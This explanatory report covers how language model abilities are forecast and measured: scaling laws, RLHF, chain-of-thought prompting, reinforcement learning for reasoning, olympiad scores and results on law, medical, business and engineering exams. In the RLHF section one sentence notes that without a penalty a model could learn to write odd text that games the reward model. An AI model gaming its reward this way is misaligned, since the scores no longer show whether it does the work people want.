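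Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used results from about 100 public models instead of training new ones. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, so a few underlying measures of ability can summarise them. Model families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, but models with the same ability get similar scores whatever their family. Several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly followed a smooth S-shaped curve when plotted against these measures, and Ruan and colleagues could predict that curve from weaker models. Their method does not rely on parameter counts, which are a poor guide across families, as a comparison of LLaMA with GPT-3 shows. But to forecast a model that does not exist yet, a developer still has to estimate how much ability its training will produce.

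Recent methods do not rely on a fixed formula. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future accuracy from its accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on model families it was not trained on. The error on a single test can still be much larger than the average, and the network may predict poorly if a new model behaves unlike those in the training runs it learned from.

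*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) has the easier goal of predicting how models will rank against one another. A ranking is often enough for a developer choosing between two sets of training data, but a university could not use it to predict whether next year's model will pass its exams.

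## What did training after pretraining and longer reasoning add?

Forecasts based on pretraining compute leave out whatever developers do to a model afterwards. Until about 2023, this made little difference to scores on multiple-choice exams. Post-training made models much easier to use, but GPT-4 scored about the same on these exams before and after it. Since 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length on problems whose answers a program can check, which has raised scores far more, especially in mathematics, science and programming.

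### Learning to follow instructions

The simplest kind of post-training is instruction tuning. Developers collect instructions with good responses and train the model to predict the responses token by token, as in pretraining. Chung, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, did this to Google's PaLM with 1,836 tasks, many of them older benchmarks rewritten as instructions. OpenAI lists the resulting model, Flan-PaLM, at 75.2% on MMLU, compared with 70.7% for the best outside model without instruction tuning. Part of that gap comes from the testing method, because Flan-PaLM reasoned through each question several times and its most common answer was used.

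Good responses are expensive to write, and it is easier for people to say which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to thousands of prompts, and GPT-3 trained on them as in instruction tuning.
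2. The tuned model wrote several responses to each prompt, and contractors ranked them. A second network, the reward model, learned to score responses so that the preferred ones scored higher.
3. The tuned model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the training program adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable.

The reward model turns the scores *r* of two responses into a probability that people will prefer A to B:

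$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that the contractors prefer A is 73%. If they preferred A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If they preferred B, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them. The third step also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from the version produced by the first step. Otherwise the model could learn to write odd text that happens to get high scores.

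On a test of common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. When it had to work from a supplied text, it made up information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3. This training took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. But scores on some academic benchmarks fell, which the developers called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining text into the third step.

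The InstructGPT team also tuned copies of GPT-3 on two collections of benchmark tasks like those used for Flan-PaLM. The contractors preferred InstructGPT to these versions. Instruction tuning on benchmarks and training on human preferences therefore improved different things.

### GPT-4's exam scores before and after human feedback

OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of its exam collection to GPT-4 both before and after RLHF. The average hardly moved, though single exams went up or down:

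| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| Graduate Record Examination, quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Law school admission test | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% |
| SAT mathematics | 91.4% | 86.2% |
| Average of all exams | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The chemistry exam has 60 questions, so even its large gain is only seven more right answers. Chance could explain many of these changes, so the average is more reliable. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

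That is reasonable for multiple-choice questions, but OpenAI's prompts included solved examples with explanations, so the pretrained model could learn the format without post-training. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for essays, because a model that follows instructions has an obvious advantage there. That advantage probably helped ChatGPT on its law exams, which included essays.

Human feedback did make GPT-4's answers more reliable. Before this training, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at avoiding popular misconceptions, but OpenAI reports a large improvement afterwards. The trained model still made some errors. When asked for the surname of a guitarist named Elvis whose father was an actor, it chose Presley instead of the correct answer, Perkins.

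The same training worsened calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives each of a set of answers a 70% probability, about 70% of them are right. The pretrained GPT-4 came close to this on MMLU, but the post-trained version was much further off. The pretrained model's probabilities would therefore have been a better guide for a student deciding which answers to double-check.

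### Writing out the steps

GPT-3 did badly at problems that required several steps, partly because it had to answer at once. A chain of thought lets the model work towards the answer in writing. Take this physics question:

A 2 kg block starts from rest, slides down a smooth ramp from a height of 5 m, and continues along a rough floor. The coefficient of friction is 0.25 and g is 10 m/s². How far does it slide along the floor? (A) 5 m, (B) 10 m, (C) 20 m, (D) 40 m.

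Without a chain of thought, the model must produce a letter as its very next token. It has one pass through its layers to find the block's energy, find the friction force, divide one by the other and match the result to an option. With a chain of thought, it can first write:

- Energy at the bottom of the ramp: 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 joules.
- Friction force on the floor: 0.25 × 2 × 10 = 5 newtons.
- Distance: 100 ÷ 5 = 20 metres, so the answer is C.

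Each line the model writes becomes part of the text it is continuing. By the time it reaches "100 ÷ 5 =", the next token is easy to predict. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so writing 50 tokens before the answer gives it about 50 times as many passes. But an early mistake can carry through to the final answer. If the model wrote 2.5 newtons for the friction, correct arithmetic would then give 40 metres, which is option D.

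*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed models a few examples with the reasoning written out. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, PaLM's accuracy rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Small models gained little or nothing, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the examples with the sentence "Let's think step by step". This raised the accuracy of one version of InstructGPT from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic word problems. The added sentence can't have taught the model arithmetic, so the model must already have been able to do most of these problems.

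### Minerva: more technical text

Google's Minerva combined written reasoning with more training on technical material. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*) continued PaLM's pretraining on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. Ordinary programs for cleaning web pages often strip out formulas, so the team wrote software that kept them. The largest Minerva model was trained on about 26 billion additional tokens, equal to roughly 3% of PaLM's original training text.

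| Test | PaLM | Minerva, one answer | Minerva, vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 58.8% | 78.5% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |
| University science and mathematics problems | 7.1% | 17.6% | 30.8% |

The university problems were 272 exercises from MIT courses, in subjects such as differential equations, special relativity and solid-state chemistry. Minerva still got more than two thirds of them wrong, compared with almost all for PaLM.

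The extra text barely improved scores on school problems, which are written in everyday language and need only simple arithmetic. It nearly quadrupled the score on MATH, where a solver needs notation and standard techniques that are rare on ordinary web pages. Better prompting doesn't explain this gain, since PaLM was also allowed to write out its steps. Minerva's 50.3% on MATH greatly surprised the forecasters in June 2022. A good part of that score came from voting, as the last column of the table shows.

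### Voting over several answers

A model can write several different solutions to the same problem, and a program can then count the final answers and choose the most common. Suppose that each answer is simply right or wrong, and that the model is right 60% of the time, independently on each attempt. A vote of five is right when at least three attempts are:

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683$$

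Five votes therefore raise accuracy from 60% to about 68%, and 101 votes raise it to about 98%. If accuracy starts at 40%, five votes lower it to about 32%, because each vote is more likely to be wrong than right.

Minerva solved only a third of the MATH problems at the first attempt, but voting still improved its score because wrong answers to open questions tend to differ from one another. If the correct answer is 17, and 30 of 100 attempts reach it while the other 70 are spread over 40 different numbers, 17 wins the vote.

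Real gains from voting also depend on how accuracy is spread over the questions. A model that always solves half the questions and solves the other half 20% of the time is also 60% accurate on average. If each question has only one possible wrong answer, a majority vote over five attempts keeps the first half at 100% but lowers the second to about 6%. The total falls to 53% because voting removes random slips but can't correct a mistake that the model usually makes.

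### How reasoning models learn

Chain-of-thought prompts use whatever style of reasoning a model picked up in pretraining, and reasoning models get further training in it. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. OpenAI says it trains these models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, but it has not published the full recipe. AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* gives an outside guess that the recipe combines reinforcement learning on automatically graded problems with fine-tuning on high-quality data.

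The Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions, and a program checks the final answers. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. The program then compares each reward *r* with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose two of eight solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right solution gets an *A* of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The training program makes the tokens of the right solutions more probable and those of the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to *A*. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers become more common.

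The reward depends only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by bad reasoning gets the full reward, while a good one with a slip in the last line gets none. If all eight solutions are wrong, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time. If the model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of eight contains a right solution less than 1% of the time.

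DeepSeek first applied this to its pretrained V3 network without instruction tuning. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% with one attempt per problem. The average solution grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek did not reward length, and the model began to recheck its work and try other approaches. Its solutions also mixed languages and were hard to read. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples at the start of training and other kinds of training later.

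The results for o1 were similar. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that GPT-4o solved 12% of the same problems on average, while o1 solved 74%, or 83% when its answer was chosen by a vote among 64 attempts.

### What longer reasoning buys

Longer reasoning helps because a model can test an idea and start again if it leads to a contradiction. Taking a vote among separate attempts lacks this advantage because no attempt can build on another. In OpenAI's tests of o1, accuracy rose by roughly the same number of points each time the compute spent on an answer doubled. If each doubling added 5 points, going from 50% to 70% would take 16 times the compute.

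A team led from Stanford tested the effect of length more directly in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 problems with long worked reasoning. When the model tried to stop reasoning, their program could make it continue by inserting the word "Wait". The model often went on to find its own mistake, and its AIME score rose from 50% to 57%, which is only two more of the 30 problems. Repeated insertions eventually made the model repeat itself. But the experiment changed the length of the reasoning while keeping the model and the problems the same. Comparing long answers with short ones would be misleading, because models write more on hard problems and are more likely to get them wrong.

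### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, so it provides a yearly measure of these advances. Contestants, who must be under 20, have nine hours over two days to solve six problems worth seven marks each. They must write full proofs, so guessing the final answer earns few marks.

| Year | Systems | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
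| 2024 | Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 |
| 2025 | OpenAI; Google DeepMind | 35 each |
| 2026 | Huawei; RedNote | 42 each |

The 2024 score was one mark short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 each company's model read the problems in ordinary English, wrote its proofs within the contest's time limit, and solved five of the six.

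Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported that a model from the company behind the Chinese social media app RedNote was the first AI to get a perfect score at the contest. Huawei also announced a perfect score for its Celia system. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), the companies received the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and RedNote states that its rules allowed no human help and that the contest's organisers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks.

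The investor Deedy Das also gave the problems to four other systems, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI, and reported a perfect score of 42 for each. The test was unofficial, but it suggests that by July 2026 a perfect score no longer depended on one company's method.

The rise from 28 to 42 can't be credited to reasoning training alone, because the 2026 models also had stronger pretraining and the problems vary in difficulty from year to year. But the scores do show how far models had come, with both kinds of training, in mathematics that requires long arguments.

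### Does the training create ability or draw it out?

Reinforcement learning rewards solutions that the model itself has written, so it might only make a model do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The models trained by reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models they started from caught up and then overtook them when both had dozens or hundreds.

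An invented example shows how both can be true. Before training, a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. Afterwards, it solves A 90% of the time but never solves B, because training made it drop the unusual approach B needs.

| | Average with one attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 16% | Almost 100% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

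A model that makes many attempts can also reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues read a sample of the reasoning on hard problems and found some valid solutions, so luck does not explain the whole result.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion. The team trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with rewards given at random, and its score on a set of MATH problems still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, but they seem to have strengthened the model's existing habit of reasoning in computer code. They did little for models from other families, so results from Qwen models alone are a poor guide to reinforcement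 learning in general.

The best evidence on the other side comes from longer training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model regularly solved some puzzles that the original model failed however many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the original model had been weakest. Because the original model was small and had already learned from R1's solutions, the experiment doesn't show what longer training would do for a large model straight from pretraining.

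The best reading of these experiments is that short training runs mostly draw out abilities the model already has and make them more reliable, while longer runs can build new skills in stages. As the model improves, it starts to solve slightly harder problems some of the time, and it can then learn from those successes. Pretraining still sets the starting point, because a model that never succeeds gets no useful reward. The distinction between old and new abilities matters less in an examination. A candidate hands in one answer, so raising the chance of solving a problem from 2% to 80% greatly raises the expected mark, whether or not the ability is new.

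### Equal loss, unequal scores: GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's loss figures make it possible to compare models with nearly equal pretraining. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic has its own version. Both rest on item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together. In a simple form, the expected score on a benchmark is:

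$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

The slope *s* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 127 would score about 21%, and one with an ability of 149 would score about 71%.

These abilities come from Anthropic's index and are for GPT-4o and o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released 11 months later. The table also lists Epoch's own values. The losses and the index come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

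| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |

o3's underlying network has a loss of 0.902 and GPT-4o's has a loss of 0.904, so o3's typically gives the true next token only 0.2% more probability. Yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on one index and 18 points higher on the other. GPT-4.5, which was much better at prediction but had no reasoning training, scores between the two. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning.

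The two indices can't be mixed freely. *Epoch AI*, a set of notes on the organisation, explains that Anthropic's version relies heavily on internal benchmarks. But both indices rank these four models in the same order, so the choice of tests is unlikely to have produced the gap.

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 give a cleaner comparison because they share one pretrained network. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 and R1, released less than a month later, at 139.7. The gain of nearly 7 points is smaller than o3's but comes almost entirely from post-training and the longer answers it produces. OpenAI had more time to improve its data and methods for o3, and outsiders can't separate the effects of those changes from the effects of reinforcement learning.

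Across the industry, the best score on Epoch's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. At the slower rate, going from GPT-4o's score to o3's would have taken about three years. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures, but not on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine learning tasks that allow only five attempts to submit working code. This is possibly because developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such tasks, though there were also too few early results to detect a change reliably.

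The timing also differed between companies. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) notes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's speed-up is simply the effect of large-scale reasoning training, a year later. That explanation would weaken METR's tentative view that help from AI was the main cause, but it rests on a similarity between two noisy curves.

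In 2026 the pattern reversed, and OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster without a matching change in the trend of the capability indices. Techkoll describes a possible explanation that METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich published on 5 December. Loss measures how well a network predicts one token, while the indices let a model write any number of tokens before it answers. Models differ in how well they use those extra tokens, and if they get better at it, scores can rise while loss stays flat, as happened between GPT-4o and o3. A later model that improves mostly at prediction, and less at using long reasoning, can show a sharp drop in loss while its scores stay on the old trend.

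METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports. One way to test it would be to give older and newer models the same token limits. If the hypothesis is right, the newer models' advantage in prediction should be clearest when the limit is small.

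## Which university examinations have models sat, and how did they do?

Better pretraining and longer reasoning have also raised models' marks on examinations written for people. In the winter of 2022–23, ChatGPT passed four law exams but came near the bottom of every class. A few months later, GPT-4 beat most human candidates on many standardised tests. In 2025 and 2026, models earned A+ grades in some law courses and almost full marks on national entrance tests. The studies vary widely in quality. In some, examiners marked answers without knowing which ones a model had written, while others are informal trials by a single professor or reporter.

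### Four law exams in Minnesota

The law school study has the best design of the early ones. Jonathan Choi pasted each question into ChatGPT with a standard prompt and formatted the answers to look like a student's script. After the blind marking, Choi and colleagues removed the ChatGPT scripts before they set the students' final grades. The taxation exam was the exception, because it was entirely multiple-choice and left nothing to the marker's judgement. ChatGPT's C+ average came from these results:

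| Course | Type of exam | Grade | Place in class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional law | Essays and multiple choice | B | 36th of 40 |
| Employee benefits | Essays | B− | 18th of 19 |
| Taxation | Multiple choice | C− | 66th of 67 |
| Torts | Essays and multiple choice | C− | 75th of 75 |

These passes were real but weak. A student with a C+ average earns credit towards the degree but goes on academic probation. Professors at Minnesota rarely give a D or an F, so even the last-placed torts exam got a C−. The competition was also strong, since 99% of the school's 2022 graduates passed the bar examination, the licensing test for American lawyers, on their first attempt.

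ChatGPT did better on essays, where it beat about 17% of the students on average, than on multiple-choice questions, where it beat about 7%. It was weakest at calculations. In taxation it got 8 of 29 mathematical questions right, about what guessing would give, but 16 of the other 31. Asking it to write out its reasoning did not help. It got 44 of the 95 multiple-choice questions right with reasoning and 51 when it gave just a letter, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

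ChatGPT's law exam essays were clear and well organised, and they usually stated the law correctly. One gave a solid account of a notoriously difficult rule about when the federal law on employee benefits overrides state law. ChatGPT was much worse at working out which legal issues were raised by a long invented story, as a typical law exam question requires. In one constitutional law question, it clearly identified only one issue out of five.

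ChatGPT also tended to state a rule without applying it. In torts, for example, it correctly wrote that liability depended on whether the defendant had caused the injury, but did not examine whether the facts showed this. Some of the other marks it lost are weaker evidence about its legal ability. For example, it discussed two well-known parts of constitutional law that the course had not covered, which a student who had attended the classes would probably have avoided.

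### Five questions from a Wharton final

The business school result rests on much less evidence. In *Would Chat GPT3 Get a Wharton MBA?*, Terwiesch (2023) gave ChatGPT five questions word for word from the final exam of an operations management course and marked the answers without blinding.

Three of ChatGPT's answers got an A+. One was to a question that asked which step limited the output of an iron ore plant. A reactor in the plant holds 200 tons of ore for four hours, so it can process 50 tons an hour, less than any other step. ChatGPT correctly identified the reactor and explained its answer well.

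ChatGPT did worse on a similar question about a cranberry plant. The plant has five docks, and unloading a truck with 75 barrels takes eight minutes. Each dock can handle 7.5 trucks an hour, so the five can handle 5 × 7.5 × 75, or about 2,800 barrels an hour. ChatGPT multiplied 5 by 8 by 75 and gave the answer as 300, although that product is 3,000. It then correctly named the dryer as the bottleneck, even though the dryer's capacity of 600 barrels an hour was twice the capacity it had calculated for the docks. Terwiesch thought the answer deserved a C at best.

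The last calculation concerned a voting kiosk. Ten voters arrive at random each hour and take five minutes each on average, so the kiosk is busy five sixths of the time. The standard formula for the average wait is:

$$\text{wait} = \text{service time} \times \frac{\text{share of time busy}}{1 - \text{share of time busy}} = 5 \times \frac{5/6}{1/6} = 25 \text{ minutes}$$

ChatGPT answered 50 minutes, which is how long the kiosk is busy in an hour. After a hint to use queueing theory and a second attempt, it gave 30 minutes, which is the wait plus the five minutes of voting.

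Terwiesch gave the model an overall grade of B to B−, just enough to pass a test that had once let students skip the course. The hints didn't inflate this grade, since the first attempts alone averaged slightly above a B. But he graded only five questions, which he chose himself, rather than a whole exam. The law school study is therefore much better evidence that a model could pass a university course in early 2023.

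### Medical questions

Kung and colleagues tested ChatGPT on about 350 sample questions from the medical licensing test, after removing those with images. The questions came out in June 2022, too late to be in ChatGPT's training data. Two doctors marked the answers independently, and a third settled disagreements.

The best-known scores from this study leave out answers too vague to mark. A real examination would give no credit for such answers, so these stricter scores count them as wrong:

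| Form of question | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multiple choice | 36.1% | 56.9% | 55.7% |
| Multiple choice with reasons for each option | 41.2% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Open question without options | 45.4% | 54.1% | 61.5% |

Only one of the nine scores reaches the pass mark of about 60%. The two sets of figures imply that ChatGPT gave no clear answer to about a third of the Step 1 questions in their original form, and a medical student who did the same would almost certainly fail.

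Google had reported a stronger result a few weeks earlier. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, tested Flan-PaLM on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the licensing test. The model wrote out its reasoning several times for each question, and its most common answer was counted. It scored 67.6%, more than 17 percentage points above the previous best. The comparison with ChatGPT is rough because MedQA's questions are older, and Kung and colleagues think many of them were probably in the training text of earlier models.

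Flan-PaLM's score above the pass mark on multiple-choice questions was a poor guide to the quality of its advice. The same team also asked doctors to judge its longer answers to questions from the public. The doctors found that 61.9% of these answers agreed with the scientific consensus, compared with 92.9% of answers written by clinicians. They thought that 29.7% of Flan-PaLM's answers could lead to harm.

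Google then adapted the model to medicine using a few example answers, and called the result Med-PaLM. Agreement with the consensus rose to 92.6%, and the share of potentially harmful answers fell to 5.8%, slightly below the clinicians' 6.5%. By May 2023, Med-PaLM 2 had reached 86.5% on MedQA, according to *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023). That paper credits Med-PaLM with the first passing score on MedQA, at 67.2%, although Flan-PaLM had scored slightly higher before the adaptation.

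### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on the same tests

In March 2023, OpenAI published results for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on a much wider range of examinations. These are some of them, with the approximate share of human candidates who scored lower:

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Examination (out of 400) | 213 (10%) | 298 (90%) |
| LSAT, for law school admission (out of 180) | 149 (40%) | 163 (88%) |
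| Graduate Record Examination (GRE), quantitative (out of 170) | 147 (25%) | 163 (80%) |
| GRE verbal (out of 170) | 154 (63%) | 169 (99%) |
| GRE writing (out of 6) | 4 (54%) | 4 (54%) |
| AP Calculus BC (out of 5) | 1 (0–7%) | 4 (43–59%) |
| AP Chemistry (out of 5) | 2 (22–46%) | 4 (71–88%) |
| AP English Language (out of 5) | 2 (14–44%) | 2 (14–44%) |
| AP English Literature (out of 5) | 2 (8–22%) | 2 (8–22%) |

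A bar score of 298 is a pass in every state that uses the exam, though a later re-analysis disputes the 90% figure.

These were simulations without official examiners. OpenAI used the latest public past papers or bought practice papers from 2022 and 2023. For most multiple-choice sections, it tested its prompts on one paper, then ran a second paper once for the final score. One or two contractors who had marked such essays before graded the formal essays, and OpenAI marked other written answers using the official guidelines. It then combined the section scores using the best available approximations of the official formulas, which for the AP exams came from a study website. Collaborators at Casetext, a legal technology company, and at Stanford University ran the bar exam.

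GPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received only a placeholder for any diagram in a multiple-choice question. This explains little of the gap between its scores and GPT-4's. Without images, GPT-4 still scored 157 on the quantitative part of the GRE, ten points above GPT-3.5, and its bar and calculus results stayed the same.

English was GPT-4's clearest weakness among the AP subjects. In AP English Literature it got 69.1% of the multiple-choice questions right, a higher share than in calculus, but its overall grade was two points lower. Grade boundaries differ between subjects, but its essays must have lost a lot of marks, even though OpenAI had put a high-scoring sample essay in the prompt to encourage more sophisticated writing. In AP English Language, GPT-4 also did poorly on the multiple-choice questions, getting 51.1% right.

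GPT-4 got the top grade of 5 in American history, American government and art history, although contractors marked essays in those subjects too. It may have done better there than in English because a history essay can earn marks for relevant facts and a standard argument, while an English essay depends more on a close reading of one passage.

### Whole degrees and real submissions

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on written questions from 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The models passed the non-project assessments of many core courses in several degree programmes.

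The test left out projects, which are an important part of an engineering degree, and covered only text questions, so it doesn't show that either model could have graduated. But its finding is more believable than a claim, later withdrawn, that GPT-4 had solved every question in a test set from MIT's mathematics, electrical engineering and computer science courses.

Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues submitted scripts written entirely by AI to the real examination system at the University of Reading in England (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The scripts were for five psychology modules, covering every year of the undergraduate degree. The markers did not know about the AI scripts, and 94% went undetected. On average, the scripts' grades were half a grade boundary higher than real students' grades, or about five marks out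 of 100 on the usual British scale.

This is stronger evidence about written work than OpenAI's essay scores, because the examiners had no reason to treat the AI scripts differently from the rest. The study covered only one subject at one university, and only unsupervised assessment, where students can most easily use AI themselves.

### Law grades in 2025 and 2026

Law professors at the University of Maryland have tested new models on their own final exams several times, so their results show progress at one school. TaxProf Blog's *AI Gets Its First Law School A+s (And An A In Tax)* (2025) reports that o3 earned three A+s, an A, an A−, two B+s and a B on eight exams from spring 2025, graded on the same curve as the students. Three semesters earlier, GPT-4-turbo had earned grades from B+ to D.

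Two of o3's lowest grades had identifiable causes. In administrative law, o3 relied on *Chevron*, a Supreme Court decision about how far judges should defer to government agencies. The Court had overruled *Chevron* in 2024, and the decision overruling it was not in o3's training data. In secured transactions, the professors had forgotten to give o3 an important part of the instructions.

Unlike in the Minnesota study, the marking was not blind, so a professor who knew that a script came from AI could have been harsher or more generous. The professors proposed a stricter test for the next semester, in which the registrar would put the AI's answers into the normal exam software. They also planned to tell the model to make occasional spelling mistakes, as students in a hurry do.

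The following spring, GPT-5.5 earned grades from A+ to B+, according to TaxProf Blog's *Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?* (2026). The professors saw no clear improvement over o3, although GPT-5.5 used a higher reasoning setting. Excluding its two explained grades, o3 also earned grades from A+ to B+. The professors suggest that performance on law exams may have plateaued, as on some other legal tests, but accept that the result could be noise in a small sample.

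The evidence for a plateau is also weak because letter grades stop at A+. A model that writes the best script in the class by a wide margin gets the same A+ as one that narrowly comes first. Three of o3's eight grades were already A+, so further progress could show only in the other five. Scores before conversion to letter grades would be more informative.

### Computer science and engineering papers

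Models did less well on technical exams in 2024. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (Gabay, Maoz and colleagues, 2025) used 200 questions picked at random from exams that Tel Aviv University set between 2001 and 2018. Data structures are ways of organising information in a program, such as lists and trees. The team gave each question to the models ten times, half of them with an instruction to work step by step.

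| Model | Multiple choice | Short written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.5 | 61.5% | 49.3% |
| Guessing | 28% | |

Two much smaller models did little or no better than guessing on the multiple-choice questions. Telling the models to work step by step again made no real difference, perhaps because the plain prompt also let them write out a solution before choosing an answer.

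The models did best on basic topics such as arrays and lists, and worst on topics such as amortised analysis, where they got only 34% to 40% right. Amortised analysis finds the average number of steps an operation takes over a long series of operations. Suppose a program stores items in an array with one space, and doubles the array whenever it needs more room. Adding the fifth item takes five steps, because the program must first copy the other four. But adding eight items takes 15 steps, eight to write the items and seven to copy earlier ones, which averages fewer than two per item. A student has to reason about the whole series, because looking only at the slowest addition gives the wrong answer.

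The grading and the choice of questions probably inflated the models' Tel Aviv scores. Many of the multiple-choice questions required students to justify their choice, but the researchers checked only the models' final answers. They also left out the open questions, on which they expect models to do worse. But GPT-4 translated the questions from Hebrew with only brief human checks, so translation errors could have lowered the scores.

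Reasoning models did better on a harder set of exam papers a year later. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (Akbari Neisiyani and Taghizad, 2026) tested four models in October 2025 on Iran's national entrance papers for doctoral study in electrical and computer engineering. The test used 433 of the 440 questions from 2024 and 2025, excluding seven ambiguous ones. Each model answered the four-option questions once in Persian and once in English.

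| Model | All questions | Text only | With a figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.9% | 84.4% | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | 82.8% | 71.6% |
| Grok 4 | 71.7% | 82.1% | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.3% | 82.8% | 53.5% |

The models scored almost equally on questions without figures, so the differences in their overall scores come mainly from how well they read circuit diagrams, waveforms and similar images. Two of the models scored lower on electrical than on computer engineering because 61% of the electrical questions had a figure, compared with 23% of the computer questions. Adjusting for this removed the gap.

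Language made little difference to the total scores, although each model got 14% to 20% of the questions right in one language and wrong in the other. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between attempts, which the study did not measure because each model answered only once in each language.

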